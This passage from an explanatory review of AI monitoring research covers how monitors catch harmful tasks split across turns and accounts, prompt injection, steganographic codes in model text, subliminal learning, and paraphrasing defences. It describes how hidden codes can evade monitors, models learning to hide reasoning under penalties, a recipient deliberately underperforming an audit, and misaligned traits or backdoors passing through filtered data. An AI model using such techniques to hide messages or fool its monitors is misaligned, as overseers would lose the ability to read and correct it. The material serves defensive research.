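Someone can also split a harmful task into requests that each look ordinary. This is harder to judge with agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, because a single small step often gives too little context to reveal harm. An agent copying files into a folder, for example, may be organising them or stealing them. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors on agents that operate a computer. The monitors generally did better when they could also read the agent's reasoning, which linked the steps. In rare cases, though, they overanalysed the reasoning and judged harmful actions to be harmless.

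Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much earlier turns add to a monitor's judgement. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless tasks of the same form. A model played the agent and simulated its tools. The same model, Gemma 4, served as the monitor, with different instructions and different amounts of the transcript. They also tested prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as an email the agent opens, contains instructions the user never gave.

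The table gives results for four versions of the monitor, each allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. A flag is timely if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the step that completes the task. The last column is the chance that the monitor scores a harmful transcript higher than a harmless one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks with a timely first flag | Score on injected instructions |
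|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78% | 33% | 0.92 |
| The whole history | The intent of all the messages together | 96% | 17% | 0.52 |
| The whole history | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 0.99 |
| Passages selected from the history | The agent's current action | 93% | 50% | 0.99 |

Adding the history raised the share of split tasks caught from 78% to 94% or more. How the monitor uses the history also matters. In the two middle rows, both versions read the same text, but the one that judged the whole conversation failed almost completely on injected instructions. The harmless transcripts in that test also contained a malicious instruction, which the agent had ignored. A monitor that reacts to the presence of malicious text will therefore flag harmless and harmful transcripts alike, while one that uses the history to interpret the agent's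 latest action can tell them apart.

The same mistake also led the monitor that judged everything together to flag split tasks too early, usually before the agent had done anything harmful and often one message before, in response to the user's request. An early warning is useful for some purposes, but a monitor that stops work at the first ambiguous request also stops people whose next steps would have been legitimate.

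These monitors also misjudge refusals. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent declined at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors meant to judge only the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. With nearly every model, the version that judged the whole conversation gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8 or more out of 10. This is the wrong verdict for an output monitor, because a refusal gives its recipient no help with the task.

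The percentages may be higher than a live service would achieve, because one model wrote all the agents' messages, language models also labelled where the harm began, and nobody in the main test adapted their requests to get past the monitor. The comparison between the rows is more reliable than the figures themselves, since all four versions judged the same transcripts.

Showing a monitor more text doesn't always help. Pramod and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors often did better with less information, which motivated the version that first selects relevant passages. They also cite a study of an agent that spread a hidden task over many changes to a program. Monitors given more of the history still missed the task, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

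### Joining separate conversations

A running record needs to carry over between conversations. *Magnet* (2026) reports that monitors fail when a harmful goal is spread over several sessions, because no single session contains enough evidence of it. It recommends that defenders track what a user has been able to produce so far instead of trying to infer intent from each request. As in query auditing, the monitor would check what a new reply adds to everything the person already has, but it would be guarding a capability instead of a salary. Deciding what to keep in the record is difficult, though, and *Magnet* also found that reducing the history to a single simple measure can lose the relevant evidence.

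The same person may also use several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cite a hacking campaign against about thirty targets that Anthropic described in 2025, and which the company identified by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. They built a monitor to do this automatically while the requests are arriving:

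1. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion, using only its own conversation.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its content, and places it in groups with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. If the request scores highly, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

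They tested this on simulated traffic that mixed parts of harmful cybersecurity projects with ordinary conversations. With ten times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the system caught between 81% and 87% of the projects while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor using the same language model caught 75% at a similar false-alarm rate. With a hundred times as many harmless conversations, the system caught 66% and the ordinary monitor 55%, at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%.

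Pooling evidence therefore helps, but much less than the history did in Pramod and colleagues' test. It works only if the separate parts are similar enough for the system to group them, and Brown and colleagues state that it does not solve the problem. The false-alarm rates are also high for a public service. Even 1.5% of harmless conversations is about thirty times the share of queries that Anthropic's final system flagged, although a conversation can contain many queries.

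The delay was less of a problem because the language model rarely read across accounts, so about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with the ordinary monitor. Another result supports collecting evidence from outside the conversation. The system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, but within a single conversation the rate stopped rising after roughly 8,000 tokens.

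### What deployed monitors read

Companies now use all of these amounts of context, usually in layers. Anthropic's basic unit is the exchange. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes classifiers that detect both requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs, and send flagged requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations at the account level and may take action against the user.

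For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, along with real-time scans of certain conversations and classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can interrupt an answer. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour by the model to all external use that involves tools. It based this on an internal system that reads all of an agent's steps, including the chain of thought.

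The most detailed account of memory between conversations is OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs that somebody may harm themselves or others. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them when they might change the meaning of a later request. The summaries go to the model that writes the reply, not to a separate monitor, but they address the same problem, since a question that is ordinary from most people may be alarming from someone who described a plan for such harm last week.

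In tests with several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. The announcement gives no starting rates, so we can't tell how large the remaining problem is. Graders gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could do more harm than an error about one message, because it affects how the system treats the person in later conversations.

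A monitor with a longer memory also keeps more of what people write. OpenAI restricts its summaries to serious safety concerns and keeps them for a limited time. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

One way to limit this is to read more only where there is already reason for suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this approach for cybersecurity. For accounts it assesses as higher risk, the company gives its monitors more context and has the model refuse a wider range of requests. The initial assessment must then be made with less context, so a person whose every conversation looks ordinary may never reach the closer check.

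## What if writer and recipient share a code the monitor lacks?

Reading earlier turns or linking separate accounts helps a monitor only if the evidence is somewhere in the record. When the writer and recipient have agreed on a code in advance, part of the evidence is missing from the record. In the hotel's parking call, only somebody who knows about the arrangement can tell that the polite closing phrase means "Ms Rao is here", and a monitor can't learn that from the transcript alone.

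An operator without the code may still detect a hidden message in a text. Cryptographers have mostly looked for signs in the text itself. A newer approach measures how much the text helps its recipient.

### The prisoners' problem

Researchers usually introduce steganography with a story by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, which *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) retells. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden, Eve, reads all their letters. Visible encryption would alert her, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

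In 1998 Christian Cachin turned the story into a definition, which *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) summarises. Let *C*(x) be the probability that an innocent writer produces the text *x*, and *S*(x) the probability that a writer with something to hide produces it. The system is ε-secure if the relative entropy between the two, summed over all possible texts, is less than ε:

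D(C ‖ S) = Σ C(x) × log(C(x) / S(x)) < ε

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. At zero the system is perfectly secure, and *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* points out that no warden, however clever, can then distinguish texts with hidden content from texts without it.

Suppose the hotel's assistant normally ends 10% of its replies with the polite phrase. The accomplice calls once a day, Ms Rao is in the hotel one day in five, and the assistant uses the phrase on exactly those days, so it ends 20% of these replies. With natural logarithms, the relative entropy is 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.2) + 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.8), or about 0.037. If an honest assistant and a signalling one were equally likely, a monitor that saw one reply would do best to flag it only if it contained the phrase, and would be right 55% of the time. After several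 hundred replies, it would almost certainly detect that the phrase was twice as common as usual. But if Ms Rao stayed only one day in ten, the phrase would appear at its normal rate, and counting it would not reveal the signal.

The operator could expose this code by generating control replies without Ms Rao's booking, because those replies would lack the phrase. But the operator would need to know which fact to delete, and to recognise the phrase as significant among the other small differences between replies.

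How much a writer can hide depends on how much the text could plausibly vary. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) describes perfectly secure systems in which the number of hidden bits approaches the entropy of the innocent text. A reply about when the pool opens therefore has little room for a hidden message, while a chain of thought several pages long has far more.

Cachin's method relied on knowing the distribution of innocent text, and a warden needs the same knowledge to detect a departure from it. She can get it by reading the letters of prisoners she has no reason to suspect. Anwar and colleagues argue that collecting such a sample of a model's reasoning is circular, because the operator would first have to know which chains of thought contain nothing hidden. A sample from another model doesn't solve the problem either, since normal reasoning varies a good deal between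 models and training methods.

Researchers often ask another model whether a chain of thought looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss hidden content in normal-looking text, and it can flag strange text that is only a harmless leftover from training. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes used odd words in its reasoning, and it is still unclear whether these were an attempt at a code.

### Comparing two readers

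Anwar and colleagues start from the idea that a hidden message useful to its recipient should eventually affect what the recipient does. An auditor can therefore measure how well the recipient performs a task with and without the text, and compare the improvement with that of a trusted reader. The trusted reader is a model of similar ability that the operator trusts and that does not have the code.

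Both improvements are amounts of usable information, measured by a score such as the share of correct answers. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

gap = recipient's improvement − trusted reader's improvement

normalised gap = gap / recipient's improvement

One use Anwar and colleagues suggest is looking for reasoning that hides hints for passing difficult software tests. Suppose the recipient passes 15% of the tests without the reasoning and 85% with it, while the trusted reader goes from 15% to 45%. The recipient improves by 70 percentage points and the trusted reader by 30, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 40 / 70, or 0.57. More than half of the recipient's improvement came from content the trusted reader couldn't use. The other 30 points came from content that any reader of that ability could use, which an ordinary inference check can judge.

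Subtracting the final scores gives the same 40 points only because both readers started at 15%.

Cachin's definition is a special case of this one, in which readers must judge whether a text comes from an honest writer or a signalling one, the two are equally likely, and the recipient always knows. In the hotel example, the recipient's accuracy rises from 50% to 100% and the trusted reader's from 50% to 55%, so the normalised gap is 1 − 5/50 = 0.90, compared with 1 for a perfectly secure system.

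A statistical test detects long hidden messages more easily than short ones, while the steganographic gap depends on how useful the message is, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap. A watermark, which a provider may hide in a model's text to show where it came from, usually produces no gap because it doesn't help anyone with the task. This dependence on usefulness is mostly an advantage for an operator worried about harm.

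### Tests with planted codes

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model to keep track of a series of coin flips. One reasoned in plain words, one used a few codewords, and one used a larger set that included those few. Each version then read the others' reasoning and tried to give the final state of the coin.

| Recipient (also the writer) | Trusted reader | Normalised gap |
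|---|---|---|
| Larger set of codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Smaller set | No codewords | 0.70 |
| Larger set | Smaller set | 0.29 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

The gap of 0.29 comes from improvements of 52 points for the recipient and 37 for the reader with partial knowledge. That reader lacked two codewords, as did the reader in the pairing that produced a gap of 0.70. Counting missing codewords would therefore be a poor way to estimate how much a reader misses. A reader that already knows part of a code can probably work out more of the rest from context.

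When Anwar and colleagues made trusted readers reason for longer before answering, the gap shrank, and the readers more often worked out what the codewords meant. Longer reasoning therefore helps when a simple code leaves a pattern that a reader can work out. It would not help against a perfectly secure system, whose text has no such pattern.

In a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while it wrote programs with a backdoor, a hidden function triggered by a secret input. They tested whether a reader could recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew as they increased the training from 2,000 examples to 6,000. Trusted readers based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, a newer model. They suggest that a model from the writer's own family may share tendencies that help it decode the text, or that the newer model's stricter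 safeguards interfered. Either way, an operator's most capable model may not be its best trusted reader.

Sometimes a text carries a signal that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then predict each decision from its summary alone. In the training data, the decision depended on the applicant's nationality, which the model lost points for mentioning. It learned to write favourably about applicants of one nationality and unfavourably about those of the other. A trusted reader without that training also noticed the tone, and it and the model each predicted 88% of the decisions correctly. The gap between the model's improvement and the trusted reader's was negative, because the trusted reader started from a lower score and improved about twice as much.

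A meaning check would probably pass these summaries, because they never state the decision. An inference check should catch them, because any capable reader can infer it. The steganographic gap correctly shows no secret code, so an operator that relied on it alone would miss the disclosure. A model may also switch from an open signal to a private one, as happened after much more training in another team's earlier version of the experiment.

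The gap between the two readers also depends on what they are asked. When Anwar and colleagues asked for the applicant's nationality instead of the decision, neither reader learned anything from the summaries, even though nationality had determined the summaries' tone. In another test, they disguised the words in mathematical reasoning but left the numbers alone. The trusted reader could still find the answer, so the gap was close to zero. The gap rose sharply when the readers were asked whether the reasoning included a remark about being under evaluation, because any such remark would be in the disguised words.

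### What the comparison takes for granted

The steganographic gap is an average over many texts, so a monitor can't use it to decide whether to block a particular reply. An operator can use it to audit a model periodically, checking whether the model's text regularly helps its recipient in ways that other readers can't see.

The auditor must also be able to give both readers the same text and score what they do with it, without causing real harm. This is easy when a model writes reasoning for its own use, because the operator controls the recipient and can run it again in isolation. It may also be possible with two AI agents that exchange messages on the operator's systems. It isn't possible with the hotel's caller, because the hotel can't ask an accomplice to guess, with and without the closing phrase, whether Ms Rao is staying.

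Even a recipient that the operator controls could recognise the audit and deliberately do badly, which would make the gap look smaller. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than cheating on an ordinary test, because ignoring its own reasoning completely would look suspicious. The model would have to match the trusted reader's score without knowing it. They suggest keeping the trusted reader's identity secret or using several trusted readers.

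The audit also misses effects that appear only after the test, such as when the recipient stores a hidden instruction and acts on it a month later. A hidden message may also be useless until the recipient learns some other fact, such as whether it is dealing with a real user or a test. Anwar and colleagues prove that the gap can be exactly zero when the audit leaves that fact out and positive when the audit includes it. Auditors therefore need to make the test as similar to real use as they can.

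They also prove that no finite list of audit questions is complete. For any such list, some hidden message produces a gap only on a question that isn't on the list. For example, asking only whether the recipient can name the hotel's guests would miss a message about when the safe is unattended. A longer list can reduce the number of missed messages but not eliminate them, so they recommend choosing questions based on the specific harms the operator fears.

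### When the trusted reader is too weak

A positive gap shows that the recipient got more from the text than the trusted reader did. This can happen without any code if the trusted reader is worse at the task. Anwar and colleagues give a minimal example in which a yes-or-no fact has even odds and the text is a noisy but open clue to it. A competent reader uses the clue and is right 69% of the time. A reader that can't use it gives the same answer every time and is right 50% of the time, so the gap is 19 points.

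The same thing happened in one of their own experiments. They planted several kinds of signal in loan summaries and compared a recipient model that knew each signal with a trusted reader trained on ordinary summaries. For one signal, the recipient was right every time and the trusted reader 48% of the time, a gap of 52 points. But the summaries with that signal were also longer and more hedged than those the trusted reader had trained on, which led it to approve almost every loan. When they had it restate each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about 17 of the 52 points had come from unfamiliar writing.

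They recommend repeating the comparison with several trusted readers of increasing ability. If the gap closes as the readers improve, the original reader was probably too weak. If it persists with very capable readers, a code is more likely. A persistent gap still doesn't prove intent, because the recipient can know things about the writer's habits that the trusted readers don't. For example, Fairoze and colleagues' trained reader detected memories in Claude Opus 4.6's emails that an untrained reader missed, although Opus had not been asked to hide them.

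A false alarm of this kind can still be useful to an operator, because it shows that the trusted reader can't follow text the recipient understands and is therefore a poor monitor for that recipient.

### When the data pass every check

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case in which a model's starting weights, the numbers that training adjusts, seem to serve the same purpose as a shared list of codewords. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

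1. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher wrote data on an unrelated subject, such as sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removed anything in the wrong format or with a possible connection to the trait.
4. They trained a "student", which started from the same model as the teacher, on what was left.

Before training, the student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time. After training, it did so more than 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been given the instruction showed no such change.

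Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure computer code, which made it behave worse in general, and removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining output gave misaligned answers to neutral questions, such as calls for violence, about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for the control students. In another test, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

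Models also passed on animal preferences through short programs, even after GPT-4.1 had screened the programs for even subtle references to the animal. An output monitor would have had no reason to block these data under any of the three standards. When Cloud and colleagues put the data in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training the model on them, it chose the animal no more often than before.

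Students did not reliably acquire traits from a teacher with a different starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, but they reportedly share a starting point. This resembles a steganographic gap, in which the same text affects one recipient but not a comparable one, except that nobody agreed on a code. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a trait changes the teacher's choice of numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, and that only a model with the same internal structures connects that change with the trait again. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

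Later experiments suggest that a shared starting point matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number sequences. They counted the runs in which the student became more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal.

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
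|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also tested where the signal was by replacing the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping how often each number appeared but not the order. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in the Pythia models and between 5% and 36% in the OLMo models. Part of the signal can therefore be in how often each number appears across thousands of examples, which a monitor that judges one example at a time can't detect. Earlier studies of chat models found that similar changes removed most of the effect.

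Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when they tested it with the standard opening instruction used in training, but in only 13% without it. The untrained model's rate was 9%. However, Tang and colleagues obtained the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. The two teams used different models and settings, which may explain the disagreement.

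Most of this work concerns simple preferences. Nature Asia reports that the researchers regard this as a limitation and that the mechanism is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that keeps naming owls may have acquired only the idea of an owl, not a liking for it. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to learned abilities and backdoors. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student can pick up a trait related to the teacher's instead of the same one, so a developer that tests only for the original trait may miss the change.

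A developer that trains on another model's output therefore can't rely on screening the text. Cloud and colleagues recommend also checking where the data and models came from. The developer can also examine the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify an inherited trait from changes in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

### How far models hide messages without special training

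Subliminal learning is a side effect of training and needs no skill on the teacher's part. Using a code on purpose is harder. In March 2026, Anwar and colleagues called current models' steganographic abilities only "nascent", which is why they had to plant codes to test their measure. Earlier studies they review found that models could reason in simple codes when told to, but did worse as the text became more complex. OpenAI's later evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found no ability to hide reasoning.

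This is reassuring about what models do now, but a test of behaviour can miss an ability the model doesn't show. The tester may not have found the right instructions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

Training can also teach a model to hide information without anyone intending it. Anwar and colleagues cite experiments in which models began to hide information after being rewarded for satisfying an overseer, and others in which models penalised for using certain words in their reasoning learned to express the same steps differently. An output monitor could have this effect if a developer used its verdicts as a training signal, because the model would earn the same reward for dropping the forbidden content as for expressing it in a way the monitor can't read. A developer who does this should measure the steganographic gap before and after training.

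## Can rewording the text replace judging it?

Comparing two readers can reveal that a model's text carries a code, but it doesn't stop the code from working. In the hotel's parking call, the operator could have another model reword every reply before the caller hears it, even if it never finds out which closing phrase means "Ms Rao is here". The caller would get the same parking information with a different ending, so the signal would be lost.

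This is the **paraphrasing defence**, which keeps a text's apparent meaning but discards the exact wording and anything that only the wording carried. The operator doesn't have to know the code, suspect that there is one, or estimate what the recipient knows. But rewording doesn't prevent the disclosure in the call about Ms Rao herself. If "I can have a message brought up to her room" became "We can take a message to her room for you", the caller would still learn that she has a room there.

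Rewording can serve as a barrier between a model and whoever reads its text, including the model itself when it reads its own chain of thought. It can also test whether the original wording carried something useful, which may be the case if the model performs worse after somebody rewords its reasoning.

### How much gets through

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how well rewording blocks hidden information. A program built on a language model answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. GPT-3.5 reworded the answer, and a decoder that knew the hiding scheme tried to recover the string. Roger and Greenblatt tested several simple schemes, some adapted from watermarking.

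They estimated the hidden information from how often the whole string arrived intact. If a string of *n* bits arrives intact with probability *f*, and is otherwise completely scrambled, the average amount that gets through is roughly

n × f − H(f)

where H(*f*) is again the entropy of a two-way outcome. For example, a 30-bit string that arrives intact one time in 20 gives 1.5 − 0.3, or about 1.2 bits per answer.

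Some schemes could hide several bits in an answer without noticeably harming its quality. After rewording, nearly all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer, or less than 3 bits per kilobyte, since the answers averaged between about 750 and 1,300 characters. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most still carried more than 1 bit.

At that rate, a model could hardly hide a long piece of reasoning. A 200-word plan has about 1,200 characters. Even compressed to one bit per character, the plan would take 400 kilobytes of text to hide, the length of a novel. Roger and Greenblatt worry mainly about hidden reasoning and conclude that good paraphrasing would make it mostly useless.

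A short secret is different because it may be only one bit, such as whether Ms Rao is staying at the hotel, and an accomplice who can call repeatedly can combine several weak signals. The rate is also an average. In the 30-bit example, the decoder gets nothing useful 19 times out of 20, but the other time it gets the entire string, which is enough to pick out one possibility from a billion. An operator that fears a single serious leak should therefore check how often a whole message gets through, as well as the average number of bits.

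The figure applies to the schemes and models of 2023, and Roger and Greenblatt explain that it could be too high or too low. Their programs could use long computations and settings agreed in advance, which a model might not manage on its own. But a much more capable model might find irregularities in language that no researcher would think of.

Later work, including that of Anwar and colleagues, found that information carried by a text's content can survive rewording. This is because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the content. A paraphraser can describe a loan applicant's job in different words but can't leave it out, so a reader can still draw the same conclusions from it. A more faithful paraphraser preserves such conclusions more reliably, which is also why patient profiles that a model had cleaned and paraphrased still exposed much of their original information.

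### What the barrier costs

The paraphraser must preserve the quality of the text, but it should not be able to read a hidden message and pass it on. Roger and Greenblatt therefore had a weaker model reword a stronger model's answers. A weaker model may not understand a text well enough to identify what it can safely change, such as the order of two steps in a program. Even if it does, it may be unable to write an equally good alternative. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising the stronger model for text that is hard to reword, for instance by favouring standard examples and strict coding conventions.

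Using GPT-3.5 to reword GPT-4's answers raised the price by about 5%. It also raised the waiting time by about 50%, because GPT-3.5 was only twice as fast as GPT-4. On maths questions, the reworded answers kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, but on general requests the quality score fell by 8%. The loss is likely to be larger where the exact words matter, as in a poem.

Rewording can also introduce errors. Anwar and colleagues compared a gentle paraphraser with an aggressive one, which they told to disrupt every possible channel for a hidden message. A model then compared samples of the loan summaries before and after rewording, and found damaged content in 3% of the gently reworded summaries and 16% of the aggressively reworded ones. In one case, the aggressive paraphraser turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount. In another, "12 years" became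 "a decade and a half".

The errors also skewed toward approving loans. When a model decided loans from summaries that contained no hidden signal, aggressive rewording reduced its overall accuracy by only 3 percentage points. But its accuracy on loans it should have rejected fell from 67% to 59%, while its accuracy on those it should have accepted rose from 71% to 74%. The vaguer wording removed some of the reasons for rejecting applicants. When a monitor wrongly blocks a reply, the caller gets no answer, but a careless paraphraser can give the caller a false one.

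A developer must also decide whether to use the paraphraser during training. According to Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, training with the paraphraser discourages a model from reasoning in a private dialect, because the paraphraser would garble it and the model would score worse. But the model may also learn to encode information in ways that survive paraphrasing. Schulz suggests, among other options, training without the paraphraser and adding it only in deployment. If performance holds up, the developer can have some confidence that the model isn't relying on encoded reasoning. If performance drops, the developer could train with one paraphraser and deploy a very different one.

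### Rewording as a test

Encoded reasoning means useful steps that a model stores in the wording or format of its chain of thought, where a human reader would not see them. A model could learn to do this during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct answers, because a correct answer earns the reward whether or not the reasoning is legible. At Anthropic, Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, tested for this in four steps:

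1. Collect 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right answer to a maths problem.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them in a standard style, with some random variation.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which has not been through reinforcement learning. Train one on the original reasoning and the other on the reworded version.
4. Compare how many new maths problems each copy solves.

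The two copies' scores were very close, whereas the copy trained on the reworded version should have done worse if the original wording had carried useful steps. The reasoning mattered, because copies did poorly when Roger trained them to answer with no reasoning or to count to 3,000 before answering. Rewording the text in separate pieces gave slightly worse results, but those paraphrases were also less consistent in style.

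Anthropic has since used the same kind of test on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and colleagues object that each possible result has two explanations:

| Result | If the test worked | If the paraphraser failed |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies do equally well | The model did not rely on encoded reasoning | The encoding survived rewording, and the second copy learned it too |
| The copy trained on reworded text does worse | The model relied on encoded reasoning, and rewording removed it | Rewording damaged the ordinary reasoning |

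The copies could also score equally if neither can learn the code from a limited number of examples, even though the original model uses it. Neither copy would then benefit from the encoded steps.

Both failures occurred in their loan summaries with planted signals. Before rewording, a model trained to use any one of the six signals predicted every loan decision correctly, while a model without the signal could be right only about 70% of the time. After gentle rewording, with instructions adapted from Roger's, the trained model was still right at least 84% of the time for five of the six signals. Aggressive rewording disrupted more of the signals, but it also caused the errors in the summaries.

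The researchers had deliberately taught the model these signals. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that an encoding that arises on its own may be less sharply defined and easier to disrupt. A loan summary also leaves a writer more freedom than a maths solution does. Anwar and colleagues' results therefore show that a paraphraser can fail, but not how often it failed in Anthropic's tests.

Roger had already raised several of these concerns. The paraphraser might change too little, or change the text in a consistent way that a model could learn to reverse. A drop in performance might only mean that the new style was harder for the base model to learn. Encoded reasoning might also have helped the original model find good solutions during training, and the second copy could then imitate those solutions without the encoding.

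In reply to critics, Roger offers a rough upper limit on how much encoded reasoning contributes. If rewording destroys at least a fifth of it, its full contribution is at most five times the difference in accuracy between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points. Reasoning as a whole adds more than 50 points, so most of the benefit would have to come from the visible steps. A difference of 5 points on a future model would be much more worrying, because encoded reasoning could then contribute up to 25 points.

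This argument depends mostly on the assumption that rewording destroys at least a fifth. In the loan experiment, gentle rewording had no measurable effect on three of the six signals. The limit is therefore reasonable for encodings that depend on details of style, which Roger could see the paraphraser changing, but it doesn't cover information in the content. Roger worries more about encodings in the content, though he guesses that current models use little of either kind.

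### Making the reasoning clearer

Plain rewording can close the steganographic gap by making the text useless to everyone. Anwar and colleagues wanted a paraphraser that would instead explain the text to the trusted reader. They trained a small model to reword the reasoning of the model that tracked coin flips with the larger set of codewords. They rewarded the paraphraser for a small gap between the two readers and penalized it whenever its rewording changed the original model's answer.

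The reworded reasoning was close to a translation. The trusted reader gained much more from it than from the original text, the original model gained about as much as before, and the gap between them almost disappeared. A second paraphraser, trained for correct and unchanged answers but not for a small gap, did not have this effect.

For an operator, this has an advantage over a barrier because it could let a monitor read reasoning that was previously illegible. But the training relies on the steganographic gap, so it shares the gap's limits and would not help with the hotel's caller. The code in the experiment was also very simple, and a paraphraser trained on it might not work on other codes.

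### Measuring how much the wording matters

Another approach skips the training of new copies and tests the model on its own reworded reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, call their measure *paraphrasability*. They record the probability that the model gives its answer after its original reasoning, *p*, and the probability that it gives the same answer after a reworded version, *q*:

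paraphrasability = (log q − log p) / −(log q + log p)

A score near 0 means rewording makes little difference, while a score near −1 means the answer depends heavily on the wording. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is −0.84.

The formula is very sensitive when the model starts out nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores −0.83, almost the same as the much larger fall from 0.90 to 0.30. The score alone therefore can't show how much performance the model would lose. To avoid relying on single values, Liu and colleagues compare the model's scores across a set of questions with its scores before the training that might have caused a problem.

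They tried it on three kinds of puzzle, using an open model they had trained to write its reasoning in a fixed code. The measure distinguished this model from one trained on ordinary reasoning, and gave similar scores with a different paraphraser. However, the signal tended to be strongest early in training and fade later, most visibly on one of the puzzles. A developer that checked only the finished model might miss it, so the researchers recommend checking throughout training.

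Because the measure uses the original model, it doesn't depend on whether a fresh copy can learn the code. It still depends on the paraphraser, which could leave an encoding intact or damage ordinary reasoning. Liu and colleagues also warn that changing the reasoning can give a model unfamiliar input, and that a good score doesn't show that the reasoning faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

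### Requiring performance to survive

A stricter standard would require a model to behave and perform about as well when a paraphraser rewords all its intermediate reasoning. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) call this *paraphrase invariance* in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* and discuss it as a possible addition to their main proposal, a measure of how much computation a model can do without putting it into words.

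The rewording would have to be frequent. If the paraphraser intervened only occasionally, the model could reason in a hidden code between interventions and then state its conclusion in ordinary language. The paraphraser would scramble the coded steps but preserve the conclusion. Frequent rewording takes a lot of extra computation, because the model has to process the changed text again instead of reusing its earlier work. Sheffield and colleagues therefore expect developers to reserve it for important cases, such as security work or a model that monitors others.

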